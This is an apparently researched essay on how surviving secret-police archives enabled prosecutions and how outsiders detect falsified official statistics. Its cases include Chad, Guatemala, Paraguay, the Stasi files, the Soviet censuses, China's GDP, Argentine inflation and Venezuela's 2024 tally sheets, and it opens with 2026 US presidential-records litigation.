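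Several groups with experience of the law disagreed with the administration in briefs to the appeals court. American Oversight, one of the plaintiffs, summarizes the briefs in *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). Seven former leaders of the National Archives wrote that the agency does most of the work of compliance, which is now largely a routine matter of information technology. Twenty-five former security officials from both parties' administrations wrote that the Act had not made their advice less candid. They also argued that it protects presidents, because the only record of what a foreign leader promised is often a memo in a predecessor's files, and a president without that memo has to rely on the foreign government's account.

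Three judges heard the appeal on 16 October. According to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, they asked whether a president who owned his papers could sell them, and Judge Cornelia Pillard suggested that a relative might sell them to a foreign adversary. The Justice Department's own opinion gives this concern some support, since it quotes a court saying that presidents before Nixon could sell or bequeath their papers. The government's lawyer, John Bailey, replied that a former president would look after the records better than a hostile successor. Pillard called an earlier version of this argument "sad" and partisan.

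Judge Justin Walker, a Trump appointee, had doubts about the Act. He asked whether Congress could demand similar disclosure from the Supreme Court, and whether a foreign adversary could use AI to mine the stored records. The second concern has some merit, because a central archive is a better target for spies than scattered boxes. But it is a reason to guard the archive well rather than to let each president decide what goes into it.

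The panel had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Edney thinks the administration wants the case to reach the Supreme Court while its own lawyers can still argue it.

### The allegations at the Interior Department

A separate law, the Federal Records Act of 1950, governs records at government departments, and the Justice Department's opinion did not declare it invalid. In August 2026 American Oversight (2026) opened an investigation into allegations that Interior Department staff routinely shredded documents and used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. *Democrats warn Interior not to shred official documents* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that later that month Democratic lawmakers were asking whether officials had broken federal records laws and whether they could trust the department's inspector general to investigate.

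The accusations became more specific after the November elections, when Democrats won control of Congress starting in January. On 10 November, *Whistleblowers tell Democrats documents linked to Trump’s construction projects are being destroyed* (Serfaty and Grayer, 2026) reported that whistleblowers had told House Democrats that records of President Trump's building projects in Washington were being destroyed. *WARNING* (Taylor, 2026) credits the story to CNN. *Interior Department Records on Trump DC Projects Destroyed?* (Henderson, 2026) lists a golf course, an arch and a ballroom among the projects. The whistleblowers said the destruction was happening before Democrats took over. The Interior Department called the claims "100% false".

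Neither side has published conclusive evidence. Officials would have a motive to destroy records before a new majority can issue subpoenas, but the timing also gives the administration's opponents a reason to assume that they did. Representative Jared Huffman, a Democrat, told government agencies to preserve every record of the projects and sent the same demand to Lockheed Martin and John Deere. If those companies exchanged documents with the department, investigators could compare the companies' copies with the department's to see what, if anything, is missing.

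## What surviving secret-police files made possible

Paraguay's police did not burn their files when a general overthrew Alfredo Stroessner, dictator since 1954, in February 1989. *Paraguay* (Boccia Paz, Palau Aguilar and Salerno, 2008) reports that the police thought the papers might be useful again and kept using them until a few months before a judge found them in 1992. Security forces in East Germany, Guatemala and Chad also left large archives behind. People later used these files to convict senior officials, find out who had informed on them and claim compensation. But hardly anyone outside the security forces could read the files while the abuses were going on, so the files played almost no part in ending the abuses.

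| Archive | How it came to light | Approximate size | Main judgments that drew on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany's Stasi | Protesters occupied its offices in 1989 and 1990 | 111 km of shelved records | Few criminal convictions, but many decisions about public jobs |
| Paraguay's political police | A judge searched a police building in December 1992 for one man's records | 700,000 sheets | Convictions of police officers from 1995, and a ruling against the state in 2006 |
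| Chad's political police | Human Rights Watch visited its abandoned headquarters in May 2001 | 49,000 documents | Conviction of former president Hissène Habré in 2016 |
| Guatemala's National Police | Officials were checking a munitions depot for unsafe explosives in July 2005 | 80 million pages | Convictions in 2010 and 2013 over one disappearance, and several later cases |

The Guatemalan figure is an estimate that the archive project's assistant director gave in WBFO's *Guatemala police archive yields clues to dirty war* (2006). The Chadian figure includes old magazines and radio transcripts.

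### Who gave the orders

A political police force has to keep track of its suspects, prisoners, informers and staff. Paraguay's kept cards with suspects' photographs, addresses, jobs and trips abroad. Guards logged prisoners in and out, and agents wrote down the number plates of cars parked near meetings. A clerk with a name could find the person's card, photograph and interrogation statement within minutes. Payrolls and staff lists can show who worked in a unit when a prisoner died there, and letters between offices can show what the unit's superiors knew.

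To convict a superior under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors must prove that he had authority over the perpetrators, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Survivors can rarely show what a superior knew. They can describe a cell and perhaps the man who beat them, but they did not see the reports he sent to his superiors.

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and the DDS was his political police. Human Rights Watch and a Chadian victims' association selected 2,733 DDS documents about detention, interrogation and the organization of the force. Silva, Klingner and Weikart (2010), in *State Coordinated Violence in Chad under Hissène Habré*, used them to build a database of who had written to whom. The documents named 12,321 victims, 1,208 of whom had died in detention. The DDS had sent Habré 1,265 direct communications about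 898 detainees and told him of 38 deaths. Within six months of founding the DDS, he had moved it out of the interior ministry and made it report to him.

This is strong evidence of authority and knowledge. The evidence that Habré failed to punish anyone is weaker, because a disciplinary order could have been among the missing papers. The surviving papers may also be unrepresentative, and Silva and colleagues did not use them to estimate the total number of victims. Chad's truth commission had put the deaths at more than 40,000. Human Rights Watch (2016) could not confirm this but had no doubt that the number was in the thousands. Prosecutors did not need a representative sample for a conviction, though, because a few letters that Habré had certainly read could be enough.

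One of the documents at Habré's trial was a Red Cross request to send sick prisoners of war to hospital. He had written on it that from then on no prisoner of war could leave the prison except in case of death, and a handwriting expert confirmed the writing was his. In May 2016, a special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison for crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture.

In Guatemala, prosecutors used police files to build cases against two policemen and then the head of the force. Edgar Fernando García, a student and union leader, disappeared on 18 February 1984 after police seized him near a market in the capital. The government at first denied that the police archive existed. After it turned up, prosecutors found a recommendation from senior officers that the policemen who caught García be considered for medals. According to the National Security Archive, a research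 group in Washington, the day, time and place in the recommendation matched those of the capture. In 2010 a court sentenced two of the policemen to 40 years.

Three years later, another court convicted the former police director, Héctor Bol de la Cruz, and the commander of the unit that had seized García. The National Security Archive's *Guatemalan Court Convicts National Police Chief* (2013) describes the evidence. García's police card had "kidnapped" written in the margin. In June 1984 his family had asked a court to make the police produce him, and the next day Bol de la Cruz signed a reply saying the police had no record of his capture. Two statisticians also traced thousands of messages between the director's office and its units to show that the chain of command was working at the time. This made it harder for the director to argue that his men had acted without his knowledge.

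The court still needed a witness to learn what happened next. A former officer of the unit testified that men from army intelligence took García away that night in a white van, but the officer did not know where they went.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Update on Work in Guatemala and the AHPN* (2019) estimates that about 3 million documents in Guatemala's National Police archive contain information on perpetrators, and that about 90% include at least part of a name. Prosecutors have followed up only a tiny fraction of these documents.

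### Paraguay's denials

Martín Almada, a former political prisoner in Paraguay, wanted to know what the police had written about his arrest in the 1970s and his wife's death. Paraguay's 1992 constitution had created the right of *habeas data*, which lets people see the records kept on them. Almada told a judge, José Agustín Fernández, that the files were in a police building in Lambaré, just outside the capital. Fernández had a locksmith open the door. Volunteers passed the papers from hand to hand into trucks and then guarded them at the courthouse for days, because they feared someone would destroy the papers.

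Until then, most trials over the dictatorship's crimes had stalled because the police denied ever having held the missing. In one case, Amílcar Oviedo and three other men disappeared in 1976. The guards wrote in their log for 21 September that the four had "escaped". Investigators concluded that the police had killed them that day. The false entry was meant to hide the murders, but it also proved that the police had been holding the men. In 1995 a court convicted Pastor Coronel, the head of the police investigations department, and others of torturing and murdering Oviedo. In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Paraguay in a case that included the other three men.

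These prosecutions began before the files were found. Coronel's first conviction, for the killing of the opposition leader Mario Schaerer Prono, came in May 1992, seven months before the search. The police had said Schaerer Prono died in a shootout, but witnesses had seen him walk into the police building alive. Schaerer Prono's police card later supported the witnesses' account.

Collins (2017), in *Paraguay*, found that judges and prosecutors made little use of the archive afterwards. Survivors and families used it more, often to prove a detention when they claimed compensation. Between 1993 and 2008, the archive received more than 9,000 requests from courts and private citizens. Foreign investigators also came, especially from Argentina, because the South American dictatorships had helped each other hunt down exiles. The Paraguayan police had kept the invitation to the 1975 meeting in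 Chile that founded this alliance, Operation Condor. Argentine investigators could therefore find in Paraguay some of the information their own generals had destroyed.

No military chief went to prison in Paraguay. Some people who worked on the archive suspect that someone had already removed papers about officials still in power. A former policeman says the files were moved into the building days before the search. Nobody has proved either claim. Stroessner's party stayed in government until 2008 and returned in 2013, so opening the files did not prevent his allies from ruling.

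### Reading one's own Stasi file

Before reunification in 1990, West Germany's government wanted the Stasi files closed, while East Germany's first freely elected parliament wanted people to be able to read their own files. West German law also protected personal data for thirty years, as Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* explains. After large protests, the East German side mostly won. The German parliament passed the Stasi Records Act on 14 November 1991, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Legal Basis*, and it took effect that December.

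The *Stasi Files Act* lets people read their own files and ask for the real names of the informers who reported on them. Archive staff black out private details about others. Researchers and journalists can also use the records, and public employers can ask whether someone worked for the Stasi. If the archive learns that personal information is wrong, or the person it describes disputes it, staff attach a note and leave the original page unchanged. This lets people answer a false report without giving the new government a reason to rewrite old records.

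Private citizens have made more than three million requests to see Stasi files. Some made painful discoveries, including Vera Lengsfeld, an East German dissident who learned that her husband had been informing on her. Public employers also asked for well over a million checks on their staff. They judged most cases individually, so people with a Stasi past did not automatically lose their jobs.

The files led to few prison sentences, partly because much of the Stasi's work, such as recruiting informers, had been legal in East Germany. Erich Mielke, the minister who ran the Stasi, did go to prison, but for murdering two policemen in Berlin in 1931. Investigators had found papers from the original case in his safe.

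### Lustration and blackmail

*Lustration* means screening officials for past work with a secret police and barring or exposing those found. Czechoslovakia's 1991 law barred former agents and informers from many public posts. Hungary's 1994 law let officials with such a past resign quietly and exposed those who refused. Poland's 1997 law made candidates declare whether they had collaborated and punished only those who lied.

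The Polish and Hungarian laws came years after communist rule ended, and the political scientist Monika Nalepa tried to explain the delay in *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010). In both countries, communist leaders had agreed to give up power after opposition leaders promised, at least implicitly, not to punish them. The communists could not enforce this promise once they had lost power. Nalepa argues that the new leaders kept it because they did not know how many of their own colleagues had informed for the secret police, so opening the files could have hurt their side as well as the communists.

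Suppose lustration would expose 30 politicians from the former ruling party. An opposition party that expects to lose five of its own members has a good reason to support it. If it fears losing 40, it will probably leave the files closed. The outgoing rulers therefore benefit if the files survive but stay secret and the opposition thinks many of its own people are in them. According to Nalepa, parties became more willing to open the files once newer politicians with less to hide entered parliament. Parties that expected to lose an election sometimes passed a mild lustration law first to head off a harsher one.

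This argument explains why rulers might negotiate their way out of power without burning everything. It also shows how old records can secretly influence a democracy, since someone who knows that a minister was once an informer can threaten to reveal it. In *After Authoritarianism* (2022), Nalepa compares disclosing such secrets with purges, which remove people who served the old regime openly. Disclosure can end the blackmail, while purging officials who have no secret to protect only deprives the state of their experience. Her data on many countries fit the view that exposing secret collaborators improves democracy more than purges do. But countries that open their files may differ from others in ways that also make their politics healthier, so the comparison can't fully settle the question.

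For *Lustration and Transitional Justice* (2011), Roman David studied public trust in government by giving people in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland different versions of a story about an official with a secret-police past. They trusted the government more if it dismissed the official, and a confession by the official also increased trust. The experiment isolates the effects of dismissal and confession better than a comparison of countries can, but it measures reactions to an invented case.

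Lustration also relies on files that may be wrong. Secret-police officers had to recruit informers to satisfy their superiors, so they had a reason to register people who had told them nothing useful or did not know they were on a list. In 1991 a parliamentary commission accused Jan Kavan, a Czech politician and former dissident, of having collaborated. He spent about five years clearing his name in court and later became foreign minister. In Paraguay, according to Collins, the archive restricts lists of alleged informers because many names lack corroboration and some people may have cooperated under threat. However, newspapers had already printed a list.

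Secret-police files in Poland have been released both carelessly and selectively. In 2005 a journalist copied an index of names from the state archive that held the files, and it soon spread online. It listed informers together with people the police had only considered recruiting, and readers could not tell them apart. In 2016 the widow of Czesław Kiszczak, a communist interior minister, offered the archive papers that he had kept at home. They included a file on Lech Wałęsa, who had led the opposition and become president. Handwriting experts concluded that Wałęsa had signed an agreement to inform in the 1970s, which he denied. Whatever Kiszczak intended, he had controlled access to the file for decades.

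### Trials without the files

Argentina is the best evidence that courts can convict a regime's leaders without the regime's own files. In 1983 the generals ordered their files destroyed. Two years later, a civilian court tried nine former members of the juntas, the committees of commanders that began ruling the country in 1976. It convicted five and sentenced Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera to life in prison.

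Before Argentina's junta commanders went on trial, an official commission had documented 8,961 disappearances and about 340 secret detention centres, mainly by interviewing survivors and relatives. At the trial, 833 witnesses testified. People held in different parts of the country gave much the same account of being abducted by armed men, hooded and tortured in secret centres. The judges concluded that such similar crimes had to follow a plan from the top. The commanders had led the armed forces openly, so the prosecutors did not need secret letters to prove who was in charge. Such letters mattered more in Chad and Guatemala, where Habré and Bol de la Cruz could more easily claim ignorance.

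Argentina's prosecutors had some records. Víctor Basterra, a prisoner whom the navy forced to make false identity papers, had smuggled out photographs of officers and fellow prisoners. The courts also still had petitions that families had filed to find missing relatives. The case rested mainly on testimony, which these independent records supported.

Chadian victims, too, had persuaded a Senegalese judge to charge Habré in 2000, a year before anyone found the files. The documents later strengthened their case.

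Spain became a democracy with much less disclosure than either country. After the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, a new parliament passed an amnesty in 1977 that covered both his opponents and the officials who had persecuted them. Spain did not carry out lustration or put Franco's ministers on trial. An archive in Salamanca still had about three million index cards on Franco's opponents, so the lack of trials was a political choice, not the result of missing records. Spain's democracy still survived, even through an attempted coup in 1981.

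These cases show that accountability is possible without archives. In Argentina, the main obstacle after 1985 was also political. Two laws and a series of pardons stopped nearly all the prosecutions. After the Supreme Court struck the laws down in 2005, judges convicted more than 1,000 people, many of them junior officers.

### What witnesses could not replace

Missing files probably protect low-ranking perpetrators more than famous ones. Argentines knew who had commanded the navy, but a hooded prisoner might know a guard only by his nickname. A staff list or payroll can supply the guard's full name and posting. Basterra's photographs helped identify some officers, but most detention centres had no one who saved such photographs.

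Such evidence achieves little if the government ignores it. In 1992 Chad's truth commission called for DDS officers to be removed from security work. Human Rights Watch's *Chad* (2005) found that many leaders of the force still held important posts thirteen years later, and that their presence intimidated victims. A Chadian court convicted twenty former security agents in 2015.

When records are destroyed, families of the missing often never learn what happened to them. Witnesses can say when they last saw someone, but the killers may be the only people who know where the body is. DNA tests can identify a body only after someone finds it. In Spain, a judge counted more than 114,000 people missing from the civil war and the dictatorship, many of them in unmarked graves. Even surviving files don't always lead to the bodies. Paraguay's police log gave the date on which Oviedo and the three other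 men died, but their bodies have never been found. Missing records also leave the number of victims in dispute. Argentine human rights groups put the number of disappeared at about 30,000, more than three times the commission's count, and nobody can determine the true figure without the military's lists.

Surviving files also make it easier to clear someone's name. If the members of a dissident group know that one of them was an informer but can't find out who, they all remain under suspicion. A surviving file may identify the informer and clear the rest. A search that finds nothing against someone is weaker evidence of innocence, because officers may have destroyed the relevant page.

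Whoever later controls an archive can make it hard to use by cutting its staff and funding, without destroying any records. Guatemala's police archive once had hundreds of staff. By November 2019 it had 35, on contracts lasting a couple of months, and the government had refused foreign help to pay for more, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In 2025 the National Security Archive complained in *Arévalo Government Slow to Reverse Cuts to AHPN Budget and Staff* that a later government had done little to restore the police archive's funding and staff. Some of the records are safer because the University of Texas published a digital copy in 2011, which covered 12 million pages, or about 15% of the archive, according to Global Issues' *GUATEMALA* (2011).

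## False official statistics and how outsiders detect them

Police in Chad and Guatemala wrote fairly candid files because they did not expect outsiders to read them. Governments publish their statistics, so they have a reason to make the figures look better. But a national total covers millions of births, purchases or votes, and some of these leave traces that the government doesn't control, which outsiders can use to check the total.

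### The Soviet census of 1937

In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. His statisticians had estimated about 160.5 million, and they believed the population had shrunk in 1933, a year of famine. In *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*, Tolts (2001) cites a former official who recalled that Stalin added about 8 million himself and told the head of the statistics office that he knew which figure to give. In 1935 Stalin claimed that the population was growing by about 3 million a year. The two claims implied some 177 million people by the start of 1937.

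Enumerators counted the population on 6 January 1937. Five weeks later the head of the statistics office, Ivan Kraval, reported a total of 162,003,225 to Stalin and his prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Kraval' (1937), in *Report on the Census*, blamed the gap on the offices that registered births and deaths, whose running tally had been "steeply inflated". He noted that the population was still growing faster than those of England, France and Germany. But he also had to list the regions that had done worst, including rural Ukraine and Kazakhstan, where the famine had been severe. In a second embarrassing result, more than half of the people aged 16 and over said they were believers, in answer to a question on religion that Stalin had personally added, according to Volkov (1997), in *Как стало кривым зеркало общества* ("How society's mirror became crooked").

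The government kept the census results secret. On 26 September 1937 the party newspaper Pravda published a statement accusing the census of "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", according to *The Lost Census* from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. A firing squad shot Kraval the same day, according to statmuseum.ru's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. The government executed three successive heads of the statistical office during the terror of 1937–1939. In August 1938 a news report from Moscow, *Russia's New Census*, repeated the official charge that Kraval had led a "gang of wreckers" who falsified the count.

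Kraval's successors held a new census in January 1939, and Stalin announced a population of 170 million before they had the results. In *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, Tolts favours an estimate that the enumerators counted 167.6 million. The statistical office then added people from "control forms", which were supposed to catch anyone the count had missed, and raised the new total by 1%. If the 167.6 million estimate is right, the forms added about 1.3 million people and the 1% increase about 1.7 million, which gives the official 170.6 million.

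| Date | What the government announced | What its statisticians had |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1934 | 168 million | 160.5 million |
| January 1937 | Nothing | 162.0 million |
| January 1939 | 170.6 million | About 167.6 million |

The office also hid where people had disappeared. It counted the census forms of 758,743 prisoners, most likely from labour camps in Russia, in the totals for Ukraine and Kazakhstan. These prisoners made up 6.1% of Kazakhstan's official population.

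Time noted in 1939 that the suppression of the earlier census had raised doubts abroad about Soviet strength. In 1951 an émigré who had run a regional statistics office described how control forms were used to falsify the count. Another émigré replied that falsifying a census total was too complicated and risky even for Soviet statisticians, and most specialists agreed with him until the archives opened. The false total lasted for decades because nobody outside the Soviet state had counted the population.

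Tolts used the later census to check the suppressed one. He subtracted the estimated natural increase of 1937 and 1938 from 167.6 million and got between 161.6 and 162.2 million for January 1937. The census that led to the statisticians' deaths was therefore probably accurate.

### Where the false number enters

The 1939 office distorted its statistics mostly by editing the final figures. Officials can also distort a statistic earlier, when they collect the reports, define what to measure or combine the parts.

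Local reports are unreliable when officials' careers depend on meeting targets. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) reports that the economic output claimed by China's provinces added up to about 5.6% more than the national figure on average. The national statistics bureau knows this and adjusts the local numbers, but it has no power over the local governments that send them (NBER, *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*). *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) checked the adjustments against value-added tax data, which are more trustworthy because firms rarely overstate sales they will be taxed on. It found that the adjustments were about right until 2008 and then too small. Chen and colleagues estimate that growth in 2010–2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate.

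Chinese leaders complain about false statistics too. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told an American diplomat that official statistics were "man-made" and that he followed electricity production, rail freight and bank loans instead. In June 2026, *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) reported new cases that Beijing was targeting in a campaign. That September, the statistics bureau promised to punish false reporting, concealing data and refusing to report (Wang, 2026, *《统计改革发展“十五五”规划》发布*).

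A government can hide a decline without publishing a false number by changing what a statistic covers. In 1967 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev boasted that life expectancy had reached 70. It then declined, and the usual two-year tables gave about 69.4, which rounds to 69. So the statistics office published a figure of 70 for an unusual period, from mid-1970 to mid-1971. Later it used a four-year average of 69.50, which also rounds to 70.

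An index that combines several things, such as consumer prices, depends on the weight given to each. Suppose food prices rise by 30% in a year and all other prices by 10%. If families spend 40% of their money on food, inflation is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18%. A statistician who cuts the weight of food to 25% gets 15% without changing any prices. Statistics offices have to update their weights as people's spending changes, so a dishonest update is hard to recognize.

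### Growth measured from space

Satellite photographs of the earth at night provide a measure of economic activity that governments cannot easily falsify. Countries usually light more streets, factories and building sites as their economies grow. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used these images to test whether autocracies exaggerate growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

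Luis Martinez, an economist at the University of Chicago, combined light data from American military weather satellites with the GDP figures of 184 countries for 1992–2013. He took each country's degree of political freedom from the ratings of Freedom House, an American organization. In simplified form, his regression is:

ln(GDP) = β × ln(lights) + γ × A × ln(lights) + other terms

Here *A* measures how autocratic a country is, from 0 for the freest to 1 for the least free. β is the percentage by which reported GDP rises in a free country when its lights grow by 1%, and γ is the extra rise reported in an autocracy for the same growth in lights. The equation also includes a constant for each country, which absorbs lasting differences such as a habit of lighting highways, and a constant for each year, which absorbs changes in the satellites. If light tracked real output equally well everywhere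 and all governments reported GDP honestly, γ would be close to zero. Martinez found it clearly positive and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%.

Suppose that β is 0.20 and γ is 0.07, values invented to match the 35%, and that lights grow by 15% a year in two countries. The free country reports annual growth of 0.20 × 15 = 3%, while the autocracy reports (0.20 + 0.07) × 15 = 4.05%. After twenty years, the autocracy's reported GDP would be about 22% too high.

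An economy's structure, as well as dishonesty, could produce a positive γ, because it affects how much light accompanies growth. Farming, for example, produces little light. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, found that the link between lights and GDP differs between cities and countryside, between small and large areas, and between satellites. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP grows. They also point out that satellites now pass over well after midnight, so the images miss evening activity, such as a diner that stays open until nine.

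Gibson and colleagues mainly criticized economists who apply a ratio measured for whole countries to villages or districts. Martinez compared whole countries and used one satellite program throughout, so he avoids that mistake. Gibson and colleagues' finding about cities is a bigger problem for him, because autocracies may have urbanized differently. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez's 2017 draft of the same study, reports that differences in economic structure, urbanization, electrification and statistical capacity could not explain the result. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank paper, also found that the link varied little between groups of developing countries.

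Martinez's best reply is that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. A country's mix of farms and factories does not change much because an election is coming, so deliberate exaggeration is the most likely explanation. However, the 35% figure is an average and may be far off for any one autocracy.

### The dispute over China

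An average across countries is hard to apply to a single country, as estimates for China show. China's official growth rate for 2025 was 5.0%. *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimated 2.5% to 3.0%, differing most from the official figures on investment. The Bank of Finland's estimate, quoted in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026), was about one percentage point below the official rate. Economists at the New York Fed (2025) thought growth in the preceding years had been moderately slower than reported.

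Two studies suggest that China's official growth figures are not inflated. Clark and colleagues used night lights to decide how much weight to give bank loans, electricity and other indicators, and concluded that the official figures might understate growth. In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?*, Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025) at the US Federal Reserve built an alternative measure from data including industrial production, retail sales and other countries' trade records. It showed growth of about 5% through 2024, in line with the official figures.

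Both studies rely partly on the official numbers. Clark and colleagues scaled their estimates to match official growth up to 2012. Barcelona and colleagues assume that official GDP is informative about the long-run trend, and use the other indicators to measure the ups and downs around it. These methods can detect a government that hides a recession, but they are much less likely to detect one that adds a percentage point to growth every year.

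Records held in other countries are a better check. When a German firm ships a machine to China, German customs officers record the export, and no Chinese official can change their entry. The San Francisco Fed's *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker* uses trading partners' figures like these, but warns that trade disputes may have made them less informative since about 2018. The figures also cover only trade, while much of the dispute over China's statistics is about apartment blocks and other investment inside the country.

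### Prices in Argentina

Outsiders can sometimes repeat the government's measurements. In early 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and reported inflation soon fell well below what shoppers saw in stores. The economist Alberto Cavallo wrote software that collected prices every day from the website of a large supermarket. He found that prices rose roughly 20% a year between October 2007 and March 2011, while the official inflation rate was around 8%.

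Supermarket websites leave out rent, bus fares and most services, so their prices may not track overall inflation. To check, Cavallo ran the same test in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. Inflation measured from online prices roughly matched the official rate in those countries, so the method probably did not cause the gap in Argentina.

Prices double in about four years at 20% annual inflation, but rise by only 36% at 8%. Reporting the lower rate saved the government money on inflation-linked bonds and lowered the official poverty count. But Argentines still knew what groceries cost, and economists kept publishing their own estimates even though the government fined some of them. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data. The false figures did not keep the ruling party in power. An opposition candidate won the presidency in 2015, and the statistics office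 then rebuilt the index.

### Covid deaths in Russia

A government can undercount deaths from a disease by attributing them to something else, such as pneumonia or heart failure. It is harder to hide that the people died. Demographers therefore calculate excess deaths:

excess deaths = all registered deaths − deaths expected in a normal year

Russia registered 1,798,307 deaths in 2019 and 2,138,586 in 2020. Measured against 2019, it had about 340,000 excess deaths in 2020. The government's Covid task force had reported about 57,000 Covid deaths by the end of that year, about one-sixth of the excess.

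Not all of the excess deaths were due to the virus. Some people died because hospitals were full, while lockdowns prevented some deaths from accidents and flu. The choice of a normal year also affects the estimate. But these problems are too small to explain a sixfold gap. In December 2020 a deputy prime minister, Tatyana Golikova, attributed more than 81% of that year's increase in deaths to Covid.

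Both numbers came from the Russian state, not from an outside count. The total death count stayed usable because families need death certificates, so the state could not easily stop registering deaths. It could, however, have stopped publishing the total.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

On 28 July 2024 Venezuelans voted on whether to give President Nicolás Maduro a third term. That night the electoral council declared him the winner with 51.2% of the vote to 44.2% for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González. It did not publish results by polling station, which it blamed on a cyberattack.

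The opposition had prepared for this. Each voting machine prints a tally sheet when the polls close, and the parties' witnesses are entitled to copies. Volunteers collected and scanned the sheets and put them online, eventually covering more than 80% of the machines. The posted sheets showed about 7.3 million votes for González and 3.3 million for Maduro.

If the machines with missing sheets recorded as many votes on average as the others, they held a little over 2 million votes. González was ahead by 4 million, so he would have won even if all the missing votes had gone to Maduro.

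Maduro's government called the sheets forgeries, but they carried signatures and machine-printed codes, and the council could have exposed a forgery by publishing its own copies. The Associated Press tallied the votes on almost 24,000 of the images and found 6.89 million for González, more than the 6.4 million the council had by then credited to Maduro from nearly all the machines.

The sheets are very strong evidence of who won, but they did not put the winner in office. Maduro's police arrested protesters, González fled to Spain, and Maduro began his third term in January 2025. He lost power a year later because American forces captured him.

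### Patterns inside the figures

When there is no second count, analysts can check the official numbers for signs that someone made them up. If a polling station reports 347 votes, the 7 is close to random, so across many stations each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits and avoid others.

The political scientists Bernd Beber and Alexandra Scacco applied this test to 116 provincial vote counts from Iran's disputed 2009 presidential election. Of these counts, 17% ended in 7 and only 4% in 5. They estimated that fewer than four in a hundred honest elections would produce such an uneven result. That is suggestive, but with so many elections in the world, some honest ones will fail the test by chance. An analyst who runs five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one.

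A better-known test uses Benford's law, which predicts the first digits of numbers that range over several orders of magnitude. The expected share of numbers starting with digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Precinct results often break this rule without any fraud, because election officials draw precincts of similar size. If a candidate gets between 400 and 700 votes in most precincts, few of the counts will start with 1. After the American election of 2020, people cited Chicago precinct results that broke the rule as proof of fraud. Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook had concluded in 2011 that the test was about as useful as a coin toss for detecting election fraud.

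Round percentages are better evidence of fraud, because an official told to deliver 80% turnout may report exactly 80%. Dmitry Kobak, Sergey Shpilkin and Maxim Pshenichnikov found far too many whole-number percentages in Russian elections from 2004 onwards, both for turnout and for the winner's share. Small polling stations produce some of these naturally, since turnout among 20 voters is always a multiple of 5%. The researchers therefore simulated each station's results many times, keeping its size the same, and found that the real elections had many more round percentages than the simulations.

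Venezuela's first official result had a similar flaw. The council announced 5,150,092 votes for Maduro, 4,445,978 for González and 462,704 for the other candidates. These are the figures you get by taking exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total and rounding to the nearest vote. The odds of a genuine count of 10 million votes matching such round percentages are about one in 100 million, so someone had almost certainly calculated the votes from the percentages. A careless clerk who had only the rounded percentages could have done this honestly, so the numbers alone do not show who won.

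Analysts use turnout tests to look for stuffed ballot boxes. Suppose that 500 of a station's 1,000 voters take part and half of them vote for the president. If officials add 200 ballots for him, turnout rises from 50% to 70% and his share from 50% to about 64%. If this happens at many stations, his share will be unusually high where turnout is high. The same pattern can appear without fraud if the president is popular in villages where most people vote. Comparing neighbouring stations with similar voters reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

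Economic data can look suspicious because they are too smooth. Barcelona and colleagues compared China with 108 other economies and found that its reported growth was among the steadiest in the world by the late 2010s. Their alternative measure showed growth falling by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015, but the official figures showed little of this drop. The reported average may still be right if officials add growth in bad years and subtract it in good ones.

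### How to pass the tests

A forger who has read about these tests can prepare for most of them. He can generate the final digits randomly and avoid round percentages. He can move 15% of the opposition's votes to the president in every station, with small random variations, which leaves turnout unchanged, unlike ballot stuffing. He can also model his figures on an earlier honest election and run every published test before releasing them. A computer can do all this in seconds, and AI systems can invent entire datasets. Pattern tests therefore catch mainly careless forgers, or local officials who each falsify their own results without coordinating, so passing them is weak evidence that the figures are honest.

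Outside measurements are harder to beat because the forger has to match data he doesn't control. He may know exactly how economists use night lights, but he can't edit the satellite's archive, so he would have to keep his figures close to the truth to avoid detection. He can still tell small lies, because night lights are too imprecise to reveal an extra 0.2 points of growth. The Venezuelan tally sheets, by contrast, could reveal a discrepancy of a single vote at any station they covered.

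Outside checks may also make officials more careful. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) used night lights to identify Chinese cities that probably overstated their GDP. In one version of the test, a city that ranked 40th by light but 25th by reported GDP would look suspicious. Cities tended to exaggerate less where social media articles gave specific GDP figures, but there was no such link for articles without figures. This does not prove that publicity made cities more honest, because honest cities may attract more detailed articles.

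A ruler who cannot make false statistics agree with outside measurements can try to prevent those measurements by closing access to satellite, survey and price data or by punishing people who publish rival figures. Turkmenistan's government reported no Covid deaths and published no death totals that demographers could have used to calculate excess deaths.

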